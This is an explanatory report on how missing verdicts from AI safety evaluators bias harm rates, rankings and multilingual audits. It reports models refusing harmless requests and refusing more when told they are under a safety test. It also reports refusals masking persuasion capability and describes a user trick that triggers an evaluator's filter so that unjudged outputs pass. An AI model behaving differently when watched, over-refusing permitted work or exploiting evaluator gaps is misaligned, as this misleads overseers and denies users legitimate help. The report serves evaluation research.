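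Molenberghs and colleagues proved in 2008 that this problem is general. They take any model in which values are missing not at random, fitted to any incomplete dataset, and rewrite it in pattern-mixture form, which separates the part that can be checked against the data from the predictions for the missing values. They keep the first part and replace the predictions with the only ones that "missing at random" allows, given that part. The new model fits the observed data exactly as well as the old one.

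In their simplest example, the first of two measurements is always present and the second is sometimes missing. An item has the same structure when its topic is recorded but its verdict may be missing. Starting from the account with a 15% harm rate, the analyst would get the account with a 10% harm rate by lowering the harmful share of refused biology outputs from 90% to 40%, while keeping the refusal rate and the answered outputs the same.

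Statisticians have published tests of "at random" against "not at random", including a well-known one by Diggle and Michael Kenward in 1994. Molenberghs and colleagues explain that these tests are valid only if the assumed alternative model is true. Suppose an analyst assumes that harm scores follow a bell curve and finds fewer high scores than the curve predicts. The evaluator may have refused to score the most harmful outputs, or harm scores may not follow a bell curve. The analyst can attribute the shortfall to refusals only by assuming that the bell curve is correct.

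### Checks that remain possible

An analyst can still test whether verdicts are missing completely at random by comparing the rate of missing verdicts across recorded features. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) includes such an audit. Each judge had to score 1,200 replies from an AI dental hygiene coach on seven measures. One judge, Qwen3.8-27, had 54 missing scores, and 25 of them were for how well the reply followed instructions. If the missing scores had been spread evenly, each measure would have had about eight. Another judge's missing scores clustered in longer prompts.

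These clusters rule out the case where gaps are unrelated to the data. Either of the other two cases is still possible, since measure and prompt length might explain the gaps completely or only in part. The same is true of Claude Sonnet's refusals in the tests by Bellibatlu and colleagues. All of them fell in the COVID-19 task, but within that task Sonnet may or may not have refused the pairs it would have judged worst. Even if refusal rates were equal across topics, refusals could still depend on harm within each topic.

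Resending the missing items helps to identify temporary faults. In the dental study, the researchers ran the judges at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from a model's output. When they reran the missing items on the judges they hosted themselves, the same scores were missing again, so a temporary fault was not the cause. The result also shows that some items had little or no chance of a score under those settings, which is a problem for positivity.

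If a second evaluator answers every item and flags a much larger share of the refused biology outputs than of the answered ones, topic alone probably does not explain the refusals. The analyst can then add the second evaluator's verdict to X, although this would not reveal harm that both evaluators miss.

The most direct check is to have people label some of the refused items. The theorem of Molenberghs and colleagues applies only to data already observed, so it does not cover these new labels. A random sample of 20 of the 100 refused biology outputs would be enough to tell the two accounts apart, because reviewers should find about 8 harmful outputs if refusal is unrelated to harm and about 18 if 90% of the refused outputs are harmful.

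## How does selective refusal distort a safety conclusion?

When reviewers label a sample of the outputs an evaluator refused to judge, an analyst can estimate the error in a harm rate that left those outputs out. The error depends on the share of outputs that received no verdict and on how much their harm rate differs from that of the rest.

### The size and direction of the error

Let c be coverage, A the average over answered items and U the average over unanswered items. For a harm rate, each harmful output counts as 1 and each harmless output as 0, so the average is the harmful share. The average over all items, T, combines the two groups in proportion to their size:

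T = cA + (1 − c)U

Subtracting T from A gives the error an analyst makes by using only the answered items:

A − T = (1 − c)(A − U)

In the running example, coverage is 90%, and 6.7% of the answered outputs are harmful, compared with 40% of the unanswered outputs and 10% of all outputs. The harm rate is 33.3 percentage points lower among answered outputs than among unanswered ones. Because a tenth of the outputs are unanswered, the rate among answered outputs is a tenth of that gap, or 3.3 points, below the overall rate.

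The table keeps coverage at 90% and changes only how many of the 100 harmful outputs are among the 100 without a verdict.

| Harmful share of unanswered outputs | Harmful share of answered outputs | Error against the true 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 11.1% | +1.1 points |
| 10% | 10.0% | 0 |
| 40% | 6.7% | −3.3 points |
| 100% | 0.0% | −10 points |

The error is zero if the evaluator answers everything, or if harm is equally common among answered and unanswered outputs. Verdicts missing completely at random meet the second condition, apart from chance differences. If harm is less common among the unanswered outputs, the error changes sign and the evaluated model looks more dangerous than it is. A biology filter that mostly blocks ordinary scientific text would have this effect.

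Survey statisticians use the same formula for people who do not answer a question. *Scalable Online Survey Framework* (2019) applies it to a survey shown inside an online product, where only about 0.6% of users responded. With coverage that low, the error is nearly as large as the whole difference between respondents and other users. An evaluator with 90% coverage is much less exposed to this error, but coverage alone does not show that the answered items are representative. The National Research Council's *Nonresponse in Social Science Surveys* (2013) makes the same point about response rates, which people often treat as a summary of a survey's quality.

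Seastrom, Kaufman and Lee, in *Evaluating the Impact of Imputations for Item Nonresponse*, state that an average is approximately unbiased if the share of nonrespondents is small or if they resemble the respondents. A small share is less reassuring when harm is rare. Suppose an evaluator scores 9,900 of 10,000 outputs and 20 of those are harmful, a rate of 0.2%. If 40 of the 100 unscored outputs are also harmful, the true rate is 0.6%, three times the reported rate, even though coverage is 99% and the error is only 0.4 percentage points.

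Collecting more data does not remove the bias. Seastrom and colleagues recommend dividing the bias by the standard error, which measures how much an estimate is expected to vary by chance. For the 900 answered outputs in the running example, the standard error is about 0.8 points, so the bias is four times as large. An analyst would report a 95% confidence interval of about 5.0% to 8.3%, which misses the true 10%. With 100,000 outputs and the same pattern of refusals, the interval would narrow to about 6.5% to 6.8% and still miss the true value.

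These figures use the gold labels, so they show only the effect of missing verdicts. The classifier also gave wrong verdicts, with 42 false alarms and 6 missed harmful outputs. These raise the estimate by a net 36 / 900, or 4.0 points, while the missing verdicts lower it by 3.3 points. The two errors nearly cancel, which is why dividing flags by verdicts gave 10.7%.

The formula also applies to sensitivity, which is an average over harmful outputs only. Coverage of harmful outputs is 60%, compared with 90% overall. The 90% sensitivity on answered harmful outputs could be too low an estimate for all harmful outputs if a filter removed the most blatant harm, which the classifier would have caught easily, or too high if it removed technical material that the classifier would have misclassified.

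An evaluator's refusals can make the reported harm rate wrong even when the reported sensitivity is right. *A trivariate meta-analysis of diagnostic studies accounting for prevalence and non-evaluable subjects* (Ma, Suri and Chu, 2014) shows the same effect in simulations of medical tests that sometimes give no readable result. In one simulation, the test failed for 10% of sick people and 20% of healthy people, but failure did not otherwise depend on what the test would have shown. Dropping the failed tests left sensitivity almost unbiased but overstated the disease rate by about a tenth. When the failure rates were swapped, the disease rate came out about 8% too low.

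### How unequal coverage can reverse a ranking

Suppose the outputs in the running example came from Model 1, and the same classifier reads 1,000 outputs from Model 2, of which 80 are harmful. Model 2's harmful outputs are too vague to trigger the filter, so the classifier gives a verdict on every output. Suppose also that all verdicts for both models are correct, to leave out the effect of wrong verdicts. The reported harm rates are 6.7% for Model 1 and 8% for Model 2, so Model 1 looks safer, although its true rate is 10%.

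The reported difference between two models is the true difference plus the difference between their errors. Here the true difference is +2 points and the errors differ by −3.3 points, which gives −1.3. The ranking reverses whenever the errors differ by more than the true gap and in the opposite direction. Model 1 looks safer here because its harmful answers are detailed enough to trigger the filter, so a developer choosing by the reported scores would pick the more dangerous model.

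Even with equal coverage, refusals can reverse the models' ranking, because the evaluator might refuse mostly harmful outputs from one model and mostly harmless outputs from the other. Comparing models on the same answered items is safer, but it limits the conclusion to those items. On the four safety items that the judge in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* scored, the Brazilian model averaged 9.00 out of 10 and a rival, Tucano2-qwen, averaged 9.75. The Brazilian model would lead over all six items if it averaged more than 1.5 points higher than Tucano2-qwen on the two that the judge refused.

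Refusals by the evaluated model can reverse a ranking in the same way. For example, *DISCERN* (Huang, Tapia-Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 102 tasks that required them to analyse real biological data and notice any flaw in the data or the method. Claude Fable 5 refused many of the tasks and scored 83.8 out of 100 on the 56.9% it completed, while Claude Opus 5 scored 81.7 on the full set.

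Huang and colleagues then used Opus's result for each task that Fable refused, as if a product had passed the refused work to Opus. The combined score was 79.1, which is lower than Opus's own score. Since the two scores use identical results on the refused tasks, Opus must have done better than Fable on the tasks Fable completed. Fable's apparent lead arose because the tasks it refused were harder, at least for Opus.

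The effect was larger on a third set of tasks, which asked agents to propose a hypothesis. Fable completed only 9.1% of these and scored 76.1, higher than any other model. When Opus filled in for the rest, the score fell to 65.9, behind four other models. Huang and colleagues ranked the combination but not Fable alone, because Fable's coverage was incomplete.

In tests of dangerous abilities, a refusal can hide what a model is able to do. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) ran nine published persuasion tests on fifteen models. In one test, the evaluated model had to write a paragraph to convince another model of a false claim. GPT-5.6 Sol almost never refused outright, but 64% of its paragraphs corrected the claim instead of supporting it. More capable models tended to decline more often and therefore score lower.

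When the researchers scored only the paragraphs that supported the false claim, the models' ranking changed. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded with 91% of these, compared with a median of 63% across models. Dementaviciute and colleagues conclude that a low score on a manipulation task does not show that a model is unable to manipulate, because the model may only have refused. Someone who found a way around its refusals could get much more persuasive text.

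The 91% is also an average over selected items. It covers only about a third of the paragraphs that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote, and those may concern claims that were easier to make convincing. Counting refusals as failures measures how the model behaves in use, while excluding them measures how it performs when it cooperates. Across the eight tests with reliable scores, the rankings agreed more closely when refusals were excluded. The average rank correlation was 0.34, compared with 0.25 when refusals counted as zero, where 1 would mean identical rankings. More than half of the increase came from excluding Claude Fable 5.1's refusals on one test, a game in which it had to trick another model into saying a secret word and refused every round.

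### A deployed system always acts on a missing verdict

When an AI evaluator doesn't give a verdict on an output, an analyst can leave that item out of a calculation, but a live product still has to deliver the output or withhold it. Sending the output to a human reviewer means withholding it until the reviewer decides.

In the running example, a product that lets unanswered outputs through has a sensitivity of 54% and a false-alarm rate of 4.7%, compared with 94% and 11.3% for a product that blocks them. Neither sensitivity equals the 90% that the classifier achieved on the outputs it answered.

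The reported figure always lies between the two real ones when some harmful outputs receive no verdict and the classifier makes some mistakes on the rest. Let h be coverage of the harmful outputs, here 60%, and s the sensitivity on those it answered, here 90%:

- If unanswered outputs pass, sensitivity is hs, or 54%.
- If unanswered outputs are blocked, sensitivity is hs + (1 − h), or 94%.

A safety report that gives only the 90% therefore overstates the protection in a product that lets through outputs the evaluator did not judge, and understates it in a product that blocks them. In the second case, the report also omits the burden on users, because blocking those outputs more than doubles the false-alarm rate.

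Blocking the outputs without a verdict stops 40 more harmful outputs but also 60 more harmless ones. It is the better rule if preventing one harmful output is worth more than wrongly stopping one and a half harmless ones. In this example, a refusal is also a useful warning, because 40% of the outputs without a verdict are harmful, compared with 56% of the flagged outputs and 0.7% of the cleared ones. Letting them through treats them like cleared outputs, although the share that is harmful is much closer to that of flagged ones.

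The choice between passing and blocking unanswered outputs matters even more if users adapt. A user who learns that unanswered outputs pass could ask the model to include text that triggers the evaluator's filter, which would lower h for the outputs the evaluator should catch. Blocking unanswered outputs defeats this trick, though a user could still use it to disrupt someone else's work.

Medical researchers face the same choice with unreadable scans. Ma and colleagues reanalysed 26 studies of CT scans used to detect narrowed heart arteries, comparing four ways of counting patients whose scans were inconclusive. The table shows their estimates beside the running example. For the scans, the false-alarm rate is the share of healthy patients whom the scan did not clear.

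| Treatment of missing results | Harm classifier: sensitivity | Harm classifier: false alarms | Heart scans: sensitivity | Heart scans: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out | 90.0% | 5.0% | 98.0% | 12.6% |
| Count as negative (let through) | 54.0% | 4.7% | 91.7% | 11.0% |
| Count as positive (block) | 94.0% | 11.3% | 98.1% | 24.1% |
| Count as an error | 54.0% | 11.3% | 91.7% | 23.8% |

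Researchers disagree about the last row, the "intention to diagnose" approach, which counts an unreadable scan as a miss if the patient is sick and as a false alarm if the patient is healthy. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* recommends it to avoid overstating accuracy. Ma and colleagues object that it understates both sensitivity and the share of healthy patients correctly cleared. Their simulations support this objection when scans fail for reasons unrelated to what they would have shown.

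To match the last row, a deployed product would have to deliver the harmful unanswered outputs and block the harmless ones, which is impossible without a way to tell them apart. The row is useful as a deliberately pessimistic figure, but an operator who knows how the product handles unanswered outputs should report the row that matches.

Operators may not know the rule, because software often sets it by default. OpenAI's *Quickstart*, the introduction to a toolkit that adds safety checks to an application, explains that when a check fails to run, the application continues by default and the check returns `tripwire_triggered=False`, which means that no violation was found. In a log that stores only this value, a failed check looks the same as a clean output. If a provider's filter rejects the check's request with an error, the toolkit may well treat that as a failed check too. OpenAI calls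 this setting "fail-safe", although it lets the unchecked output through. A stricter setting raises an error instead.

Mozilla.ai's page on *gpt-oss-safeguard*, a classifier that checks text against a written policy, documents the opposite default. If the software cannot read a verdict, it marks the text as invalid and adds a separate field recording the parsing failure. The product can then block the text, and the analyst can still count the verdict as missing.

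According to Microsoft's *Content filtering*, a request that goes through while the filter is down still returns a success code, and only an error message inside the response shows that the filter didn't run. An operator who combines several such components needs to test what the whole system does when each one fails. If the application relies only on a component that lets requests through when it fails, it can allow content that another component would have blocked.

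### When an audit filters out the evaluated model's refusals

Verdicts also go missing when an analyst removes responses before the evaluator scores them. Some auditors of bias in language models discard the evaluated model's refusals because they think a two-line refusal contains nothing to score. In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) tested what this step removes.

The prompts described Americans and North Koreans with various mental health conditions. One set asked how the model would feel about a social situation, such as renting a room to the person. The other asked what action to take, for instance on housing assistance or caregiving. Three small models (Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Mistral) produced 360 responses to each set. A script then removed any response that contained "I cannot", "I can't" or "I'm not able", or was shorter than 50 characters.

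All the confirmed refusals came from Llama 3.1. In the set about feelings, it refused 43 of 60 North Korean prompts and 20 of 60 American ones, a ratio of 2.15 (95% CI 1.52 to 3.31). In the set about actions, it refused 58 of 60 and 33 of 60, a ratio of 1.76 (95% CI 1.51 to 2.07). Both intervals exclude 1, the ratio for equal refusal rates. Discarding the refusals would have left 566 of the 720 responses to score and hidden this difference.

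Kashif and colleagues then restored the 154 confirmed refusals and scored everything with seven instruments: two dictionaries of biased or hateful words, a classifier trained to detect toxic comments, and four AI judges. None of them detected the disparity in refusals.

The toxicity classifier flagged no refusals. The two Gemma judges flagged most responses of any kind, so they showed almost no difference between nationalities. The other two distinguished between responses but usually rated refusals as unbiased. On the answers alone, the Llama judge flagged responses about North Koreans 2.38 times as often as responses about Americans. Including the refusals lowered the ratio to 2.03, so the group that Llama refused more often looked less mistreated.

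Adding the refusals back to the denominators accounts for most of this fall. Filtering had left 160 of 180 American responses and 137 of 180 North Korean ones. If every restored refusal counted as unbiased, each group's flag rate would shrink by its own share of refusals, and the ratio would be multiplied by 137/160, or 0.86, taking it from 2.38 to 2.04. The match with 2.03 is imperfect evidence, because this calculation assumes no refusals were flagged, and the Llama judge flagged 9 of the 63 in this set.

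One dictionary, HurtLex, appeared to detect the problem only because it lists the word "can". The software split "can't" into "can" and "t", so every refusal matched. Including refusals therefore raised the HurtLex ratio from 0.79 to 1.18 in the set about feelings and from 0.92 to 1.50 in the set about actions. Without that entry, the ratios with refusals included fell to 0.77 and 0.97. An audit that reported the original figures would have reached a conclusion that looked correct, but for a reason unrelated to bias.

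The Llama judge flagged 17 of the 154 refusals as harmful, and in 10 of those its explanation cited unequal service. But it gave the same reason for refusals of American prompts, because it judged each response separately and had no information about how often the model refused each group. A more accurate judge would have the same limitation. Detecting the disparity requires counting refusals by group and comparing the rates.

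Even that count depends on details of the script. The first version looked for "can't" with a straight apostrophe and missed 20 Llama refusals that used a curly one, all of them responses to North Korean prompts in the set about actions. It found 71 refusals instead of 91, which made the ratio 1.15 instead of 1.76. The missed refusals went on to the instruments as ordinary answers. A reader of the resulting audit would have seen almost equal refusal rates and had no reason to suspect an error.

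The study shows that this failure can happen, but doesn't estimate how common it is. Only one of the three models refused anything, and all three are small (at most 8 billion parameters). The prompts were designed to provoke bias. North Korean prompts may also trigger refusals because of sanctions, so the disparity is not necessarily a bias against the nationality itself. One person checked the refusals by hand. A search for other refusal phrases found none, but the researchers did not check a random sample of the remaining responses for refusals the script had missed.

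Kashif and colleagues propose that audits treat refusal as a separate outcome, reporting the refusal rate for each group alongside the bias in the answers the model did give. This is a modest change, since safety tests already count refusals, and it would have revealed the disparity in both sets. It also separates two harms that need different remedies, because retraining a model to write less biased answers would not make it answer more people.

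They also recommend a separate category for responses that open with a disclaimer about being an AI and then answer. In the set about feelings, 28 of the 160 answers about Americans and 8 of the 137 about North Koreans did this. Refusals explain part of that gap. Llama wrote most of the disclaimers, at similar rates for both nationalities (18 of its 40 answers about Americans and 7 of its 17 about North Koreans). Because it refused so many North Korean prompts, its answers make up a smaller share of that group, which lowers the group's disclaimer rate. The audit therefore has to break down both refusals and disclaimers by model before comparing nationalities.

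## What does the multilingual evidence show?

An evaluator that gives a verdict on almost every item in English may leave many more items without one in another language. The refusal counts by Bellibatlu and colleagues cannot show whether this happens, because all their items were in English. Studies of other languages report three easily confused quantities: how often the evaluated model refuses, how often the evaluator disagrees with people, and how often the evaluator returns no verdict. Researchers have measured refusals and disagreement in many languages, but have very rarely measured missing verdicts directly by language. *AFRIGUARD* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026), a study of ten African languages, provides the most detailed comparison.

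### How often evaluated models refuse

In *HealMed*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave models medical questions in nine languages and counted a refusal only when the model declined and offered nothing of substance. Out of 400 open-ended answers per language, GPT-4o refused eight in Zulu, six in Swahili, one in Chinese, one in Thai and none in the other five languages, an overall rate of 0.44%. Three newer models together refused three times in 10,800 answers.

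In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026) sent harmful and harmless requests to four models in English and five Indian languages. Some prompts included a note telling the model that it was taking a safety test. The note raised refusals of harmful requests by 14.4 percentage points in the Indian languages and 10.6 points in English. Refusals of harmless requests rose from 6.9% to 11.3% in the Indian languages and by 1.1 points in English. A model's refusal rate on a test it can recognise may therefore differ from its rate in everyday use, and the difference may depend on the language.

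These rates also depend on how well the researchers' software detects refusals. When Azime and colleagues ran an existing refusal detector on responses to unsafe prompts, it found few refusals in most of the African languages. A detector they had trained on those languages found more. The existing detector processed at most 512 tokens and had no specific training in African languages, so part of the apparent difference in refusal rates between English and African languages came from the detector.

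### How often evaluators disagree with people

In January 2026, government AI safety institutes and similar offices from eight countries and the European Union published *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), a report on their joint test of Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B in ten languages. A third model judged whether each response was acceptable and whether it was a refusal, and human annotators then checked its labels. All three models date from early 2025 or earlier, so the exact rates may not hold for current ones.

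The judge's labels differed from the human labels on 18.9% of items in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean. The rate was at most 5% in English, Cantonese, Malay and Swahili. In the most common kind of disagreement, the evaluated model opened with a warning and then gave harmful information, and the judge accepted the response because of the warning.

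The order of the languages is less reliable than it appears from these figures, because the test items differed between languages. The Cantonese and Farsi sets left out jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into ignoring its rules. Jailbreaks caused more disagreement than any other category in the non-English languages that included them. Telugu and Farsi had only one annotator each. The Japanese annotators could see the judge's labels, which may have led them to agree with it more often.

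The judge also scored many English outputs in the Telugu and Japanese tests. One model answered more than 75% of the Telugu prompts in English, and 62% of the outputs in one Japanese test were in English. An evaluator's record in a language therefore depends on which language the evaluated model answers in.

Vij and colleagues break the labels down further for one set of 400 Japanese prompts. Annotators found 81 of the first model's responses unacceptable, and the judge rejected 41 of those. For the second model, it rejected 11 of 30. The judge never rejected a response that annotators accepted. It therefore disagreed with them on only 10% of the first model's responses and 5% of the second's, but its sensitivity was 51% and 37%.

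The same judge recognised only 67 of the first model's 152 refusals in Japanese. An analyst who relied on it would have reported a refusal rate of 17% instead of 38%. In Farsi, it usually missed refusals that came after an explanation, a common and more polite order in that language. In Swahili, it labelled more responses as refusals than people did. A difference in refusal rates between two languages could come entirely from the judge.

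The human reviewers can also cause differences between languages. Chen and colleagues asked medical experts to score 45 answers in each of three languages on a scale of 1 to 5, and compared their scores with an AI judge's. The judge's overall score was within one point of the expert's for 96% of Thai answers, 89% of Chinese answers and 64% of Japanese answers. The judge's average hardly changed between languages (3.85 in Thai, 3.92 in Chinese and 3.93 in Japanese), while the experts' average rose from 3.84 in Thai to 4.36 in Chinese and 4.68 in Japanese. The Japanese answers may have been better in ways the judge missed, or the Japanese experts may have been more generous. The researchers did not make this comparison in Swahili or Zulu, where the judge gave 47% and 60% of answers a score below 3.

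Agreement between two AI judges is a poor substitute for a human check. Garg and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 at chance level and 1 when two raters always agree. Their main judge and a second AI judge scored at least 0.86 in every language. Native speakers also agreed closely with the main judge in four Indian languages (0.85 to 0.91), but much less in Telugu (0.56). Four prompts accounted for 46 of the 68 Telugu disagreements, and only one person reviewed the labels, so the fault could lie with the judge or the reviewer. Either way, comparing the two AI judges would not have revealed the problem.

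Few multilingual studies check their judges this carefully. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) reviews papers from a large archive of language research. Of 650 papers that mention AI judges, only 33 used one to evaluate outputs in a multilingual setting or in a low-resource language, meaning one with little digital text or data. Four of the 33 dealt with safety or toxicity, and only one combined the verdicts of several judges. More than half compared the judge with human or gold labels, but the review counted papers that did this in only one language. The review sorts papers by task, method, judge, languages and validation, but not by whether the judge returned a verdict on every item.

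### Why "invalid" does not mean that a verdict is missing

Some responses are hard to judge in any language because they make no sense. The annotators in the joint exercise added an "N.A." label for edge cases, including gibberish, off-topic answers and responses in a mixture of languages. Vij and colleagues do not state how often annotators used this label in each language, but they observed more gibberish and invented content in Farsi, Telugu and Swahili. In Telugu, many responses counted as harmless only because they were unrelated to the prompt. An item marked "N.A." lacks a usable gold label, but the judge may still have returned a verdict on it.

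A similar label appears in Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*. They trained small models to imitate a larger model's refusals and then tested them on 315 harmful prompts in each of ten languages. GPT-4o labelled each response "safe", "unsafe" or "invalid". Its instructions define a response as invalid if it does not form a natural sentence, is irrelevant to the prompt or shows that the model did not understand the prompt. An "invalid" label is therefore a verdict on the response rather than an abstention by GPT-4o.

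To check GPT-4o's labels, the researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 grade the same responses from Llama 3 8B. The table shows GPT-4o's labels in four of the ten languages and the unsafe share with and without the invalid responses in the denominator.

| Language | Safe | Unsafe | Invalid | Unsafe share of all responses | Unsafe share without invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 305 | 9 | 0 | 3% | 3% |
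| Italian | 257 | 52 | 6 | 17% | 17% |
| Swahili | 88 | 129 | 94 | 41% | 59% |
| Javanese | 163 | 33 | 139 | 10% | 17% |

In Swahili, 41% of all responses to harmful requests are unsafe. Dropping the invalid responses, which are irrelevant or unreadable, raises the unsafe share to 59%. With Claude Haiku's labels, the shares are 42% and 55%. The two judges almost agree on the unsafe share of all responses, but they disagree about which responses are invalid, so the gap between them grows when those responses are dropped.

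In their main results, Zhang and colleagues divide the number of unsafe responses by all responses, including invalid ones, so a model can score well by being incoherent. Before training, 87% of Qwen3-8B's Swahili responses were invalid, so at most 13% could have been unsafe. After training, the model produced fewer invalid responses and more unsafe ones, and its safety score worsened partly because its Swahili had improved.

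The Javanese row contains an error, since it adds up to 335 for both judges although there were only 315 prompts. Claude Haiku's counts in the other nine languages all add up to 315, so the extra 20 are not misplaced responses from another language. The same mistake in both judges' counts would cancel out in the paper's summary of the differences between them, so the summary's match with the printed counts does not confirm those counts. If all 20 belong to one column, GPT-4o's unsafe share, excluding invalid responses, could be anywhere from 7% to 19%, which makes the apparent tie between Javanese and Italian unreliable.

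Azime and colleagues treat incoherent responses more usefully by giving their judge a separate category, "incidental non-assistance", for responses that avoid harm only because they are garbled, incomplete or in the wrong language. Such responses were common in the African languages. An analyst who counted every unhelpful response as a refusal would have mistaken these failures for caution by the evaluated models.

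### How often evaluators return no verdict

While choosing a judge, Azime and colleagues found that some candidate models would not process the material. They asked each of three models to read a prompt, written in an African language or English, and another model's response, then assess how well the response handled any risk. The table shows how many judgments failed or were blocked, with "safe" and "unsafe" describing the prompt.

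| Judge | Prompt | No verdict, English | No verdict, African languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Safe | 12 of 350 (3.4%) | 40 of 370 (10.8%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | Unsafe | 335 of 533 (62.9%) | 408 of 576 (70.8%) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Safe | 0 of 823 | 0 of 823 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Unsafe | 48 of 931 (5.2%) | 354 of 976 (36.3%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Safe | 0 of 823 | 0 of 823 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Unsafe | 1 of 928 (0.1%) | 1 of 928 (0.1%) |

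Gemini's rate of missing verdicts on unsafe prompts was seven times as high in the African languages as in English. The slight difference in the number of prompts cannot explain the gap, because even if all 45 extra African-language prompts had no verdict, the rate on the remaining 931 would still have been 33%. The researchers retried each blocked judgment up to three times, so temporary faults are also an unlikely cause.

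Gemini's missing verdicts came from a combination of language and harmful content. Gemini answered all 823 safe prompts, some of which would have been blocked by a filter that rejected unsupported languages. When harmful text is in Yoruba or Wolof, a filter or model may be worse at distinguishing a request to assess it from a request to produce it. The published counts are not enough to confirm this explanation, because they combine blocked and failed judgments and do not show whether the model or a filter was responsible.

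Claude Fable 5 already failed to judge most unsafe prompts in English, so language made less difference on those. On safe prompts, its rate of missing verdicts was about three times as high in the African languages. The researchers stopped its run early to save money, so its figures cover fewer items than those of the other judges.

These missing verdicts could make the evaluated models look safer in African languages than in English, even if they behaved the same in both. Suppose a model responds harmfully to 30% of unsafe prompts and to no safe prompts in every language. Suppose also that Gemini's verdicts are always correct and that, among unsafe prompts in the same language group, whether it gives one doesn't depend on the response. Unsafe prompts make up 54% of the African-language items but 43% of those with a verdict. The reported harm rate would therefore be 12.9% in the African languages,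 where the true rate is 16.3%, and 15.5% in English, where the true rate is 15.9%.

An analyst could correct this error by restoring the original proportions of safe and unsafe prompts, unless Gemini was more likely to skip harmful responses than refusals. The published table does not break down the missing verdicts by response type.

Azime and colleagues chose GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge because it answered almost everything. Native speakers reviewed samples of its labels in Amharic, Swahili and Yoruba and agreed with 87% to 96% of them, but reviewers did not check the other seven languages. High coverage was a sensible reason to choose this judge, but the choice may have introduced another bias. GPT-5.6 Luna, a model from the same company, received the highest scores, and earlier research has found that AI judges can favour their own outputs.

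Other studies give little evidence about missing verdicts. Zhang and colleagues removed eight of GPT-4o's 3,150 judgments because of errors, and the row totals show that four were in Swahili. They do not explain the errors, and eight cases are too few to establish a pattern. The judge in the joint exercise labelled all 400 responses from each model in the Japanese set described above. Garg and colleagues released 47,880 judged responses, the number their design should produce, so their judge seems to have labelled every one. They ran that judge, Gemma 4 31B, on their own machines, where no provider's filter could block a request.

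These results show that an evaluator can reach full or nearly full coverage on harmful material outside English. But we can't tell from them how often evaluators in general fall short, because researchers who reject an unsuitable evaluator before the main test may never publish its failures.

### How pooling languages hides low coverage

The *AFRIGUARD* counts show how an average can hide missing verdicts. Gemini returned a verdict on 64% of unsafe prompts in African languages. Adding the English unsafe prompts raises coverage to 79%, and adding the safe prompts in both language groups raises it to 89%. An analyst who saw only the 89% figure would have no reason to suspect that Gemini had skipped more than a third of the unsafe prompts in African languages, which mattered most.

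The 64% is an average over ten languages. If each language had the same number of prompts, Gemini might have missed about 36% of the unsafe prompts in every language, or it might have returned no verdicts on unsafe prompts in three languages and missed only 9% in the other seven, which is close to its English rate. The published table doesn't show which happened, and a developer launching a product in Hausa would need to know.

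A simple formula gives the lowest coverage that an average allows. Let c be coverage over all items, and let w be the share of items in one language. If every missing verdict fell in that language, its coverage would be

1 − (1 − c) / w

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. In a test with ten equally common languages, an overall coverage of 95% is compatible with 50% in one of them, and an overall coverage of 90% is compatible with none. The less common the language, the more an average can hide. If a language supplies only 2% of the items, the evaluator could skip all of them and still report 98% coverage.

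Missing verdicts can distort the reported harm rate just as unevenly, because the error they cause can be no larger than the share of items without a verdict. With 95% coverage over ten languages, they can make the overall harm rate wrong by at most 5 percentage points, but the rate for a language with 50% coverage could be wrong by as much as 50 points.

Separating the counts by language solves this only if each language has enough items. The initial experiment in *AFRIGUARD* sampled 50 prompts per language for each model. An evaluator that returned a verdict on all 50 could still fail to return one on about 6% of similar prompts, since an evaluator with that failure rate would complete all 50 about one time in twenty. The sample of unsafe prompts in each language would be smaller, so the uncertainty would be greater.

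## What does a risk-coverage curve show, and when does it mislead?

If an evaluator abstains whenever its confidence falls below a threshold, the operator can choose the coverage by setting that threshold. The operator has no such control over which items a provider's filter blocks. Raising the threshold leaves more items without a verdict and usually makes the remaining verdicts more accurate. A risk-coverage curve plots the error rate of those verdicts at every level of coverage the threshold can produce.

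### Chow's rule

The basic rule for when to abstain comes from C. K. Chow, who published on the problem in 1957 and 1970. An evaluator should abstain when the expected penalty for giving a verdict exceeds the penalty for abstaining. If every error has a penalty of 1 and a correct verdict has none, the expected penalty for a verdict is the probability that it is wrong. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses an abstention penalty of 0.2 as an example. With that penalty, a harm classifier should flag an output if the probability of harm is above 80%, clear it if below 20%, and abstain in between.

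The rule also works when some errors are worse than others. Suppose the penalty is 10 for missing a harmful output, 1 for a false alarm and 0.5 for sending the output to a human reviewer. If the probability of harm is q, the expected penalty is 10q for clearing the output and 1 − q for flagging it. The classifier should clear outputs when q is below 5%, flag them when q is above 50%, and send the rest to the reviewer.

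Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UtilityBench*, derive a version for language models that answer questions. A correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer costs L, and refusing a question that has an answer costs C. The model should answer when its probability of being right is at least

(L − C) / (1 + L)

With C set to 2, as in the main experiments, the model needs 25% confidence when the penalty for an error is 3 and 73% confidence when the penalty is 10.

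Operators often cannot say how bad an abstention is compared with an error, for instance because errors cause injuries while abstentions take up staff time. They can instead set a maximum error rate and maximize coverage, or set a minimum coverage and minimize the error rate. In *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) prove that both approaches lead to the same kind of strategy as Chow's rule, which is to rank items by expected error and accept those below a cut-off.

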